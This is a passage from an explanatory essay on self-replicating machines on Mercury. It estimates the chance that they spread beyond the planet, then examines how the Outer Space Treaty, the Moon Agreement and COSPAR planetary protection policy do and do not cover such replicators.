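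The formula assumes that the machines do not change. Selection on Mercury would mostly work against escape, because a machine that leaves takes its file with it and has no more offspring on the planet. Something similar seems to happen to plants on small islands, where seeds that travel far land in the sea. In 1996 Martin Cody and Jacob Overton reported that plants on islands off British Columbia had evolved seeds less able to travel on the wind.

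Selection could raise the risk of machines spreading beyond Mercury without ever favouring escape. It would favour launchers that throw offspring to distant parts of the planet, and some of those throws would go wrong. If every new machine on a full planet travelled by launcher and one launch in a million exceeded escape speed, 85,000 machines would leave each year. Nearly all would be lost, but the yearly chance that one survived somewhere would rise as launchers became more common and offspring tougher.

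The total risk depends heavily on whether the yearly chance of escape rises or falls. If the chance stayed at 0.1 per cent, the total risk would reach 63 per cent after about 1,000 years. If it started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every century, the total would reach that level after about 340 years. If it halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. After one successful escape, selection would no longer work against leaving in the same way, because every machine on the new world would descend from one that had survived the journey.

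### What space law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the leading space powers but does not mention self-replicating machines, so only its general duties apply to them.

Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government. A company that wanted to land replicators on Mercury would therefore need a licence. The treaty does not define how close the supervision must be. A government could supervise an EvoSphere by posting inspectors at the production centre or monitoring it remotely, but it is hard to see how it could do more than watch 850 billion self-copying machines from orbit. It is also unclear whether the actions of a machine's distant descendants would still count as a national activity.

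Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show due regard for one another's interests and to explore other worlds without causing "harmful contamination". If a state has reason to believe its plans could seriously interfere with other countries' activities, it must consult them before going ahead. A robot population meant to cover a planet would surely meet that test, but the other countries could not veto it.

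The treaty does not define contamination either. People usually apply the word to microbes, though a broad reading could include machines that consume the surface. The article also requires states to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from "extraterrestrial matter", which seems to cover a machine built from Mercury's rock and brought to Earth. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which extends to Mercury, goes further and forbids disrupting the existing balance of a world's environment, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it.

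Space agencies meet much of their duty under Article IX by following the non-binding planetary protection policy of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. The policy sorts missions by how much their targets matter to the study of life and its origins. Agencies have generally treated Mercury as Category I, the lowest, which carries no protection requirements, but the ice at its poles might be a reason to change that. In 2021 COSPAR began asking missions to the Moon's polar regions to list the organic materials they carry.

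Even a stricter category would not address self-replication, because COSPAR's policy deals with organisms and organic material, and a sterile machine made of magnesium and steel contains no organisms and perhaps little organic material. The rules for returning samples have the same gap. They are strictest for worlds that might have native life, so they could allow a capsule from Mercury to return to Earth without special precautions, even with a working replicator inside. COSPAR could close much of this gap by adding a category for anything that can copy itself from local materials, whatever it is made of.
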